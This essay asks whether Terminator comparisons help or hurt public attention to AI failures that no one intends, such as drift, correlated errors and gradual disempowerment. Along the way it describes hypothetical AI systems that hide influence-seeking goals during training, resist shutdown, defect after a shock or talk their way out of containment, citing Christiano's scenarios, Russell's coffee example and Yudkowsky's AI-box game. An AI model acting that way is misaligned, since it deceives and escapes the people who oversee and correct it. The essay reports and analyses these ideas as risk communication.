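# Whether Rogue-AI Stories Help or Hurt Attention to AI Failures That No One Intends

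## Rogue-AI framing and failures that no one intends

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm in several ways, and the one most people can picture is a machine that turns on its makers. Films made this image familiar, above all *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. People who try to warn the public about AI disagree about whether to use this image. Some think it conveys the danger. Others think it makes the warning easy to laugh off, or that it hides slower failures in which no human or machine intends harm. Surveys and experiments can settle part of this dispute, but only once it is clear what each side means, because several of the terms are ambiguous.

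### The parts of the rogue-AI picture

Rogue-AI framing presents AI risk as a system with goals of its own that escapes control and acts against people. The full version has one agent, a hostile goal, a moment of takeover and a fight. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano opens his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) with nearly the same stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He doubts that failure will look like that. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) find that in popular accounts the machine also becomes conscious first. They point out that a system can do damage without being conscious or hostile. The danger depends on what it can do, what people allow it to do and how good the safeguards are.

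Hostility is probably the easiest part of rogue-AI framing to drop. Staying switched on and having more resources help with many tasks, so a system that pursues a harmless-sounding task hard enough might seek both and come into conflict with the people who want to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki state this conditionally, since whether it happens depends on the system and its constraints. It does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. An account like this still counts as rogue-AI framing, even without hostility, because it keeps the agent and the conflict.

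When researchers test the effect of "the Terminator framing", they may be testing any of four things. The first is a picture from a film, such as a metal skull with red eyes above an otherwise sober article. The second is a film name, such as "Terminator" or "Skynet" in a headline or survey question. The third is a story, such as one in which a laboratory builds a system, the system copies itself to other computers, and people find out too late. The fourth is an argument with premises that a reader can check. Christiano, for example, argues that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system that sought influence would have good reason to score well while people were testing it, so training could produce such systems without anyone noticing. This argument mentions no film, and a reader could accept every step of it and still dislike the picture of the skull. An experiment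 on one of the four therefore gives rather weak evidence about the other three.

### Failures without a culprit

An agentless failure is serious harm from AI that no person or machine intends, though many people and machines contribute to it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin also distinguishes harm from one agent from harm that arises when many parties interact and that cannot be traced to any one of them. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complicated, tightly connected system can combine into a catastrophe even while each component seems to work as designed.

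In an "agentless" failure, no one is trying to cause the harm. The word can mislead because in AI research an agent is a system that plans and takes steps on its own, and an agentless failure may involve thousands of agents, each doing roughly what its user asked. The three kinds that matter for the dispute over framing are drift, correlated error and gradual disempowerment.

### Drift

Drift is the slow movement of a system, or of what its users tolerate, away from what people intended, with no single step that looks like a failure. For example, the University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that estimates cancer patients' chances of dying and prompts doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse, during the covid-19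 pandemic, at predicting who would die. More patients were seeing their doctors by video and fewer were having laboratory tests, so the algorithm had less information. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the 2022 study, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed, and some of those conversations might have spared people pointless chemotherapy.

The Pennsylvania case belongs here even if one considers the pandemic a sudden shock rather than gradual drift. On the ward, a missing prompt looked exactly like a patient who did not need one, so no one had a reason to raise the alarm on any particular day. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, does distinguish between shock and drift, measuring the years before the pandemic separately from its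 first phase.

Someone has to look for these failures, and that takes a lot of work. Parikh believes that several other medical algorithms weakened in the same period and says that many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs. KFF Health News reports that an audit of just two models at Stanford for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. Users can also gradually become less careful. A clerk might read every AI summary in the first month, skim them by the sixth, and sign without reading them after a year.

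### Correlated error

Correlated error is the same mistake made in many places at once because they all rely on the same or similar models. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one shared model, each still rejects 10% of good applicants, but they reject the same people, so 1 good applicant in 10 cannot borrow from any of them. The table shows the results for a million good applicants who each apply to all five lenders, and includes an intermediate case.

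| How the five lenders judge | Wrongful rejections | People rejected at least once | People shut out by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 500,000 | 409,510 | 10 |
| With one shared model for a tenth of applicants, independently for the rest | 500,000 | 378,559 | 10,009 |
| With one shared model for everyone | 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

An inspector who examines the lenders one at a time will find the same 10% error rate in every row. The middle row is the most worrying, because only a little sharing multiplies the number of people whom every lender turns down by a thousand. Computer scientists call this sharing algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

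Five real lenders would perhaps buy from five different companies, but that would reduce shared errors less than one might hope, at least with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

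Comparing models' shared errors with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this question by question, across 38 models and ten sets of test questions. Agreement in error was still above chance on average. On a scale where zero means chance, it was 0.167 among the pairs of models whose writing was most alike, by a measure based on text compression, and 0.086 among the pairs whose writing was least alike. Part of the remaining agreement may arise because hard questions are hard for every model, but even then, every model could misjudge the same person with an unusual credit history.

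People share misconceptions too, so it is useful to compare models with them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old. Asking many models and taking a vote does not solve the problem of shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that, by one measure, a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes on questions about what one sentence implies about another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong settled on the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the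 right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated something close to the lender example, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 1 applicant in 300 would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random from a set of 20, around 1 in 5 got none. Some of those résumés were presumably a poor fit for the job. Sharing a model also had a benefit in a second simulation, where each firm had one post to fill and applicants could choose among offers. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to pick from. Correlated errors concentrate bad outcomes on fewer people, and how bad that is depends on whether those people have other options.

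### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to the sudden takeovers that usually dominate discussion of AI risk.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions serve people tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or taking their custom elsewhere. But institutions also need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. They suspect that this need does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

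The economy is one example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to others. AI that can do nearly all thinking work would leave them fewer tasks to move to. This can happen without any employer intending it. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and once people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop training for it, which speeds up the replacement. Households might even get richer for a while, through dividends or state payments, while they have less and less influence over the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them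 for land and energy.

Culture also depends on people, though less visibly. Until recently an idea or ideology needed human minds to copy it, and one that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed, which roughly limited the harm. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so an idea might now spread simply because it passes easily between machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar persona in models from other companies.

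States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a population that mostly obeys without force. Even an autocrat therefore has some reason to educate people and avoid enraging them, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier" states, which live off oil or similar income, to illustrate what happens when this need weakens. A government that does not depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies, relied on AI for surveillance and policing, and let software draft its laws would need its citizens for very little, though it might still hold elections.

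Each of these losses speeds the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising that shift laws and attitudes in favour of more automation. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, they keep an income but depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, so the economic remedy makes politics more fragile. In this account, society as a whole can move away from what people want without any AI system grabbing power, even if every system follows its instructions.

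The strength of this argument depends on how far a state's need for people is what keeps it serving them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who supply little labour but do vote. If votes and courts are enough to hold a state to its purpose, people could lose their economic leverage and survive it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and liberties become easy to take away once a state can manage without the people who hold them. Rentier states offer some support for this, though oil-rich Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remains a sturdy one. The argument therefore rests on mechanisms and analogies, and no one has measured the process from start to finish. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could test it, such as the share of economic output that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. They class the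 danger as an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### How the kinds mix

Rogue-AI stories and agentless failures can overlap. Christiano's essay, for example, describes a slow scenario and a sudden one that grows out of it.

In the slow scenario, AI makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure but helps far less with the goals those measures stand for. A police force can reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor's wealth on paper can rise while the investor loses real control over resources. For a time, people notice the gap and choose better measures. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to repair without AI, so they rely on AI for the repairs too, and that AI is also optimizing for something measurable. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but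 others can reasonably reply that everyone is getting richer, and people may never agree that things have gone badly wrong.

The sudden scenario adds systems that seek influence and score well in training because doing so helps them gain it. At first they make themselves useful. Then a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to go wrong. Their failures worsen the disturbance and more systems fail, until recovery is no longer possible. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating, so they stop cooperating.

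This has conflict and a loss of control, so it is a rogue-AI story. But it involves many rogue systems, and they are dangerous because society already depends on machines that can all fail together, which is correlated error on a very large scale. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose measurable goal has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing that goal. He also expects events to look more like the stereotype if progress is very fast. The same account can describe an agentless failure or a takeover, depending on how early the writer ends it.

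### Framing, and what a message can change

Anyone who warns the public has to choose what to emphasize. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame, through which American news blamed foreign civil wars on communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and presented support for the other side as the solution.

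The rogue-AI frame easily supplies all four elements. The problem is a machine out of control, the cause is its goals, the blame falls on the machine or its reckless makers, and the remedy is to shut it down or never build it. The case of the five lenders is much harder to describe this way. The cause is five sensible purchasing decisions, no one in particular is to blame, and the remedy might be a rule about how many lenders may use the same supplier.

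Entman argues that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the question said that the cautious programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the question said that 400 people would die under the same programme. Framing does not always have this effect, because readers bring their own ideas to a text, and almost everyone's ideas about dangerous machines include some from films. Readers may not notice an emphasis that clashes with their ideas, but they may remember a passing phrase that fits.

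Entman uses "salient" to mean noticeable or memorable to an audience. Research on public opinion also uses "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks among all the issues that a person thinks important, which is the sense that matters in arguments over public attention. Salience in this sense differs from concern, which is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked. Policy support is whether they back a particular measure, such as a licence for the most powerful models. Institutional attention is the time, money and staff that governments, companies and research funders devote to a problem. A message can raise one of these without changing the others. Someone may tell a pollster that rogue AI is terrifying and then name rents and hospital waiting times as the issues that matter most, and a parliament may take up a subject because a few of its members care about it, even if hardly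 any voters mention it.

A message test, which shows people different wordings and measures which ones persuade or move them, can cover both concern and policy support in one questionnaire. Salience needs a separate question that compares AI with everything else on people's minds. Questionnaires can't measure institutional attention, which shows up in budgets and laws.

Two possible side effects of rogue-AI framing, dismissal and crowding out, need the same care. Dismissal means rejecting a warning because it sounds like fiction, without weighing the argument. Someone who considers the argument and finds a premise weak has not dismissed it, but a survey that records only concern cannot distinguish the two. Crowding out is a fall in attention to one risk caused by attention to another, and researchers also call the claim that this happens the distraction hypothesis. Showing that rogue AI gets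 more headlines than unfair lending is not enough to establish crowding out. Attention to unfair lending has to fall because of attention to rogue AI. That could happen in one place and not in another. For example, a newspaper might move its only technology reporter to cover rogue AI while its readers stay as worried about unfair lending as before.

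## The case for saying that AI risk is like Terminator

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the danger in the film was real. Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like Terminator. The blogger skluug (2022) argues the opposite in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. According to skluug, people who worry about AI are worried about Skynet, the military computer network in the films, without the time travel, and they should say so. skluug claims no relevant expertise, so the case depends on the arguments.

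### Two shared premises and a motive

skluug reduces the worry to two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Both are plausible, which is why so many writers have built stories on them, and together they are also why AI might cause an existential catastrophe in reality. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* has therefore already understood the main point. Telling them that the two have nothing in common takes away a sound frame of reference and makes them feel stupid for having used it.

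The two claims show that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is or how anyone would come to build such a system. Christiano's argument about training partly addresses those questions, but the film doesn't. The short version is probably enough for a first conversation.

skluug uses the films' dialogue to answer a common complaint, made by both Piper and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that film robots attack out of hatred. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat", including the people on their own side. In the second, Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Neither speech mentions hatred. Yglesias, who took up skluug's case in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, adds the next step in the plot, in which Skynet fires its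 missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Skynet acts to protect itself, and AI researchers fear the same behaviour, which they call instrumental convergence, from systems with harmless-sounding tasks. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how loathsome people are.

The script supports this reading, but the reading is a weaker guide to what audiences remember, because Skynet's motive gets only a few lines in films that are mostly chases and gunfights. Yglesias concedes that most people remember them as stories about an android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. A speaker who makes the comparison may therefore mean Skynet's offscreen decision, while the listener pictures an armed android.

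skluug also considers the ways in which the film really does differ from what researchers fear. The humans in it put up a fair fight, presumably because there would be no film otherwise. An AI far more intelligent than people would win easily, so on this point the real danger is worse than the film.

The objection that many researchers expect a different kind of disaster is harder to answer. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews used Christiano's two scenarios to argue that an AI disaster would not look like Terminator. Matthews took the "influence" that AI systems seek in the second scenario to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he meant control over resources of every kind, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". So although Christiano doubts the stereotype, he accepted the comparison for one of his two scenarios. He thought the Vox article was more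 accurate about the other, slower scenario, and skluug doesn't claim that any film resembles that one.

### What denial does to a listener

skluug guesses that most people who reject the comparison are not really thinking about Skynet's motives. They know that the plot sounds silly and do not want AI risk to sound silly, so they say that the two are different. But the plot sounds silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, and that is the part they want the listener to believe. If a speaker says "it's not like Terminator" and then describes an AI that resists shutdown and kills everyone, the listener may well wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

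skluug would rather admit with good humour that the idea sounds crazy and then stick to it. Yglesias sketches in Slow Boring how this might go as small talk. Asked whether the job is about Terminator, a safety researcher says that it basically is, adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, and points to the moment when a system built to defend the country decides that humanity is the threat. The correction comes immediately after the comparison, so the listener gets both.

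Comparing AI risk to *Terminator* also makes its seriousness easier to convey. People will be sceptical of any claim that something they never think about is enormously important, and softening the claim to avoid scepticism makes it much less forceful. A film in which humanity nearly dies out shows the stakes at once, and far more people have seen it than will ever read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, which Yglesias admits to having skimmed.

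Yglesias also cites a BBC article in which AI researchers who consider the fear misplaced complain about the film's influence. He reasons that if the film annoys the complacent, the worried should embrace it. But the complaints count in the film's favour only if the researchers object to it frightening people at all, and they might instead object that it frightens people about the wrong thing. Both writers are also unsure how much public awareness matters, since specialists might solve the problem or fail to, whatever the public thinks.

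### The asteroid films

As evidence that fiction can help a serious cause, skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Ord recalls that a comet struck Jupiter, that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention, and that this coincided with political support for finding dangerous asteroids. Landis, Johnson and Fast report in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that by the end of 2010 the search had found 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, which are big enough to do damage worldwide.

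skluug's quotation starts partway through Ord's answer. In the full interview, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord first says that astronomers approached Congress and won support from both parties. The comet and the films came afterwards and strengthened public interest. He thinks the astronomers "got a bit lucky" and, as skluug acknowledges, he is not optimistic that other causes can repeat their success. Koehler then points out that AI already has films that make it look like an existential risk. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so if a popular film were enough, AI safety would have had its programme long before the asteroid hunters.

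Records from the time support Ord's order of events. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, traces congressional interest to June 1989, when the astronomer David Morrison briefed about 25 staff members. The following year a House committee told NASA to study how to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids. NASA produced the studies but showed little interest in paying for a search. In July 1994, while pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 were still hitting Jupiter, Congress asked for a new plan. The plan, delivered a year later, was for a ten-year search at about $60 million, but NASA advised against it because money was short. Public fascination with the comet had faded by then, and Congress held no hearing. Even so, after a meeting in May 1997, NASA added the goal of finding 90% of the large asteroids within ten years to its strategic plan. Morrison (2002), in *The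 Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, dates the mandate for the search to 1995, so on either account the goal is older than the films.

Then, on 11 March 1998, astronomers announced that a large asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning within a day. *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) begins its history with this false alarm, and Chapman says that it reawakened Congress. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 May, when *Deep Impact* was in cinemas and *Armageddon* had not yet been released. The Christian Science Monitor's preview, *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published that day, mentions the films alongside the false alarm and the comet as reasons for public interest.

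The NASA memorandum *Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities* (Cherry 1998) records that NASA's witness told a hearing in May, before *Armageddon* opened in July, that the search budget had already doubled to $3 million. Breaking Defense (2013) instead says that the film alarmed the public and that Congress responded with hearings and the increase from $1.5 million. Before the film opened, NASA was also considering an office to coordinate the search, after a meeting of astronomers in March. JPL (1998), the NASA laboratory that became the office's host, announced it on 14 July and expected to hire almost nobody new for it. In October Chapman wrote that, as far as he knew, no extra money had arrived.

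The films may still have helped. Chapman thought *Armageddon* preposterous in almost every respect, but he believed that the two films were starting to force people to consider the danger more seriously, and that few people remained unaware of it. In a poll in early 1993, only a quarter of Americans had heard of it. According to Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids*, the films were among several factors that "arguably helped convince" some members of Congress to make the 90% goal a legal requirement. Landis and colleagues date Congress's directive to 1998 and credit the comet. Nobody can isolate the films' effect, because a comet, a false alarm, two films and a sympathetic committee all came within four years. The goal predates the films, so they can't be its source, but they could be one reason politicians stuck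 to it.

The earlier film *Meteor* (1979) offers a rough comparison. It came out before astronomers had a plan for Congress to fund, and almost two decades before the search programme began. When *Deep Impact* came out, a costed plan had been available for three years. Perhaps a film helps mainly when there is already something for newly interested people to support. Even then, interest does not guarantee money. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) describes how Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find 90% of a much more numerous class of smaller asteroids by 2020 but specified no funding. By January 2019, NASA had found only 40%.

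Asteroids were also an easier cause. The astronomers wanted a few million dollars a year for telescopes, and no industry stood to lose by it. Once they find an asteroid, they can calculate where it will go, but nobody can settle a dispute about a future AI system by calculation. The hearing does offer one encouraging example for skluug and Yglesias. In testimony that accompanies Cherry's memorandum, Chapman used *Deep Impact* as a reference point while correcting it. He told the subcommittee that a comet as big as the one in the film was a fit topic for science fiction but nothing to worry about, and that the real concern was an asteroid about a mile wide.

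### Who is listening

Aryeh Englander, who explains AI risk to newcomers, told skluug that connecting the subject with Terminator does not usually make it seem less plausible to people. Most of them easily separate the time travel and humanoid robots from the core concern, especially if he points out the differences right away. The film makes the danger feel real and frightening, when it might otherwise seem like a curious thought experiment.

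This is one person's memory of his own conversations. He could see how people reacted, and his account is enough to show that the comparison does not always lead to dismissal. But Englander gives no numbers and has no comparable group who heard the same explanation without the film. People who found the idea ridiculous may have been too polite to tell him. Because he corrected the film straight away, his experience supports using the comparison with a correction, but it is little evidence about a headline that mentions "Terminator" without one. He has also described doing well with a quite different approach, which starts from the problems of present-day AI and builds on them. Experiments are needed to find out whether film images have this effect on strangers.

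Other readers persuaded skluug to concede some points. One of them, Mauricio, argued that engineers and policy officials are busy and often already sceptical, so they decide quickly whether an idea is worth hearing, and that they might suspect the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug accepted that these groups may react differently from the public, and withdrew the claim that denying the likeness is "fundamentally dishonest", because whether one thing is like another is largely subjective.

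According to skluug, which audience matters more depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend. If companies, charities and universities can do it with modest funding, specialists are the people to convince. If it needs public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or the Apollo programme, voters must understand the problem too, and most will need a simple account. skluug had the second case in mind, but noted that public interest in climate change followed agreement among experts, who did not yet agree about AI risk.

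skluug also granted that the killer robots mislead. A listener who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a metal skeleton trampling on skulls, when the picture ought to be researchers working on a technical problem. Some readers worried that people would then think the danger lay in armed robots and that avoiding those would make AI safe. skluug was not much troubled by this. Every specific route to a takeover is unlikely taken alone, and a robot army at least has the merit that anyone can imagine it. Piper had suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison, but skluug doubted that it would leave listeners with any picture at all.

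### The failures that the comparison leaves out

Finally, skluug conceded to a reader that the essay should have made its scope clear. skluug had written about "AI risk" in general but meant only existential risk from misaligned AI, that is, from systems whose goals differ from what people intend. The reader had objected that calling algorithmic bias "like The Terminator" would be wrong, and that even some catastrophes, such as AI-enabled mass surveillance, need not resemble the film.

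Agentless failures fall outside those limits, because each can happen without at least one of skluug's premises. The Pennsylvania algorithm that failed to flag cancer patients was not more powerful than the doctors, and it had no plans of its own. The same is true of a credit model that five lenders share. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do most work better than people, but it can happen while every system does what its owner asks. Someone who has learned to recognise AI risk by looking for a machine with the wrong goals would miss all three.

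Comparing AI risk to Terminator doesn't imply that unintended failures matter less, and a careful speaker could explain that a takeover would resemble the film while a shared error would not. But in Slow Boring, Yglesias counts it as an advantage that the comparison separates his concern from algorithmic bias and lost jobs. This separation makes a conversation about takeover clearer, but it may also make it harder to warn people about a flawed model that every hospital uses, because they may not think of that as AI risk.

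The film has some material for that warning. A speech in *Terminator 2* describes how, before Skynet attacks, bombers fly without crews and build up a perfect record, a funding bill passes, and people hand over decisions about strategic defence. Each step looks sensible at the time, but together they would have left the country dependent on one system even if Skynet had never become self-aware. skluug and Yglesias both quote this speech, but only to explain why Skynet attacks.

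## The case that the comparison invites ridicule and gives a false picture

People who want to keep *The Terminator* out of discussions of AI make two distinct complaints, often together. The first is that listeners who think of the film laugh off the warning. The second is that listeners take the warning seriously but conclude that the danger lies in robot bodies, malice or a war that people could win, so they might campaign only against armed robots.

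Kelsey Piper's answer on *The Weeds*, which skluug quotes at length, contains both complaints. She said that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk with stories in which robots develop a deep loathing for humanity and come with their guns, and there is a time traveller too. She said that people who picture this will of course find the subject ridiculous. In her account, the false picture causes the disbelief, because the danger people imagine is silly. If she is right, leaving out the loathing and the time travel should remove most of the ridicule, but most of it should remain if skluug is right that extermination by machines is the part that sounds silly.

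### Disbelief

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large risks. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Yudkowsky made the same complaint in 2018 to Sam Harris, a neuroscientist who hosts a podcast. He said that people on all sides of the issue were annoyed with journalists who insisted on using Terminator pictures. Both were well placed to notice how common the pictures were, but neither describes a reader who stopped taking the subject seriously because of one. Editors presumably choose such pictures because they attract readers.

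The cryptographer Matthew Green gave an example of this ridicule when he wrote that the AI safety community seemed to be split between people with "(potentially) addressable concerns about biased content" and people who "saw Terminator too many times". He asked whether this was the limit of the field's vision. His remark about the film dismisses the second group's belief by addressing only where it came from.

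Daniel Drezner, who writes about international relations and popular culture, answered Green's question in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argued that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. History has many plagues but almost no cases of a new technology threatening to end the world. The best real comparison he had seen was with "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give a microbe new or stronger abilities to study it. Experts therefore borrow from fiction too. When Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, warned about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, he referred to *Jurassic Park*. Drezner was surprised only that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

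This explains why people borrow from films, but it doesn't show that their fear is sound. Green could accept all of it and reply that they borrow from films because nothing like what they fear has ever happened. But if Drezner is right, avoiding the comparison won't do much good, since listeners will think of the film anyway. Yudkowsky had been rejecting the comparison to *The Terminator* for years, and Green still made the joke about people who share Yudkowsky's worries.

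A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay against treating fiction as evidence comes closer to a direct observation of disbelief. The reader had given talks about self-replicating machines that might destroy civilizations across the galaxy, which the novelist Fred Saberhagen had called berserkers. Some listeners did not take the possibility very seriously, although they might worry about more ordinary threats to human survival. The reader thought that a single reference to science fiction leads many people to treat the whole argument as science fiction. But such machines are hard to believe in even without a reference to a novel, so we can't tell from the talks how much the reference contributed. The reader also worried that a vivid story can have the opposite effect and make people overrate the danger it describes.

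### The wrong danger

The error communicators mention most is the belief that AI will be malicious. In the exchange skluug quotes, Harris wanted to get rid of the "cartoon fear" that AIs will become "spontaneously malicious". Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side expects computer chips to break the laws of physics and develop a wish to be unkind. Javorsky told Scientific American that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence.

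The complaint concerns what people take away from the film, so it still applies even though, as skluug pointed out, Skynet does not hate anyone either. A person who watches for hatred may feel safe with a system that shows none. In the same interview, Yudkowsky borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that would stop people from switching it off just so it could bring someone coffee. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the interview as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

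Yudkowsky also objects to where Hollywood places the blame. He told Harris that scriptwriters need a conflict, and the conflict requires somebody to be stupid, so a character gives a powerful machine a foolish order. He worries instead that sensible people will know roughly what they want and still fail, because giving an AI a particular goal and making it keep that goal is technically difficult. Someone who has absorbed the Hollywood version may conclude that careful instructions from clever people are enough.

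People can make this mistake without seeing a film. Yudkowsky believes that he invented the best-known thought experiment in the field, in which an AI turns the universe into paperclips. In his version, the AI ends up with a more or less random goal, which happens to be best met by a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. As people retold the story, it became one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe, which again suggests that the disaster began with a foolish order. Any short, memorable story about AI may mislead people in the same way, so the problem is not specific to *The Terminator*.

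The belief that people could win is probably the most consequential error. Harris told Yudkowsky that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said on the podcast that he would unplug an AI that made too many paperclips, or shoot it with a shotgun. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson had not asked what he himself would do if he were in the box, with a less intelligent creature outside pointing a gun at him. Yudkowsky said Tyson would work out what the creature wanted to hear rather than announce his demands and wait to be shot.

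Yudkowsky had once tried to demonstrate this. Someone on a mailing list was sure that he could always keep an AI shut in, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in an online chat while the other man played its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay him $10 if he had not let the AI out after a couple of hours. The gatekeeper later sent a digitally signed email admitting that he had let Yudkowsky out. This is weak evidence, because outsiders know the result but not the conversation, and a man playing a game for $10 has less reason to hold firm than one guarding a real machine. Still, it shows that a person can be certain he would never give in and then give in to another human within hours. Tyson's confidence may have come from a lifetime of switching off machines rather than from films.

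Some of the readers who told skluug that the comparison would make people look out for armed robots blamed the films. MakoYass complained that they "spend three hours undermining the message for every 10 minutes" of lip service to it, because nearly all of that time goes to people winning physical fights against robots. Greg Colbourn thought a realistic attack would look more like everyone dropping dead at once from a toxin delivered by tiny, undetectable drones. These readers were judging the plots and had no evidence about what audiences learn from them. Colbourn's alternative is also as specific as a robot army and no easier to check.

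Yudkowsky's essay explains why such detail is a problem even when nobody believes the story. He writes that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Viewers treat *The Terminator* more like a historical case from another planet than a forecast. They evidently did not expect it to come true, since they did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date Skynet turns on humanity. But when they hear "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that did not lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had already happened.

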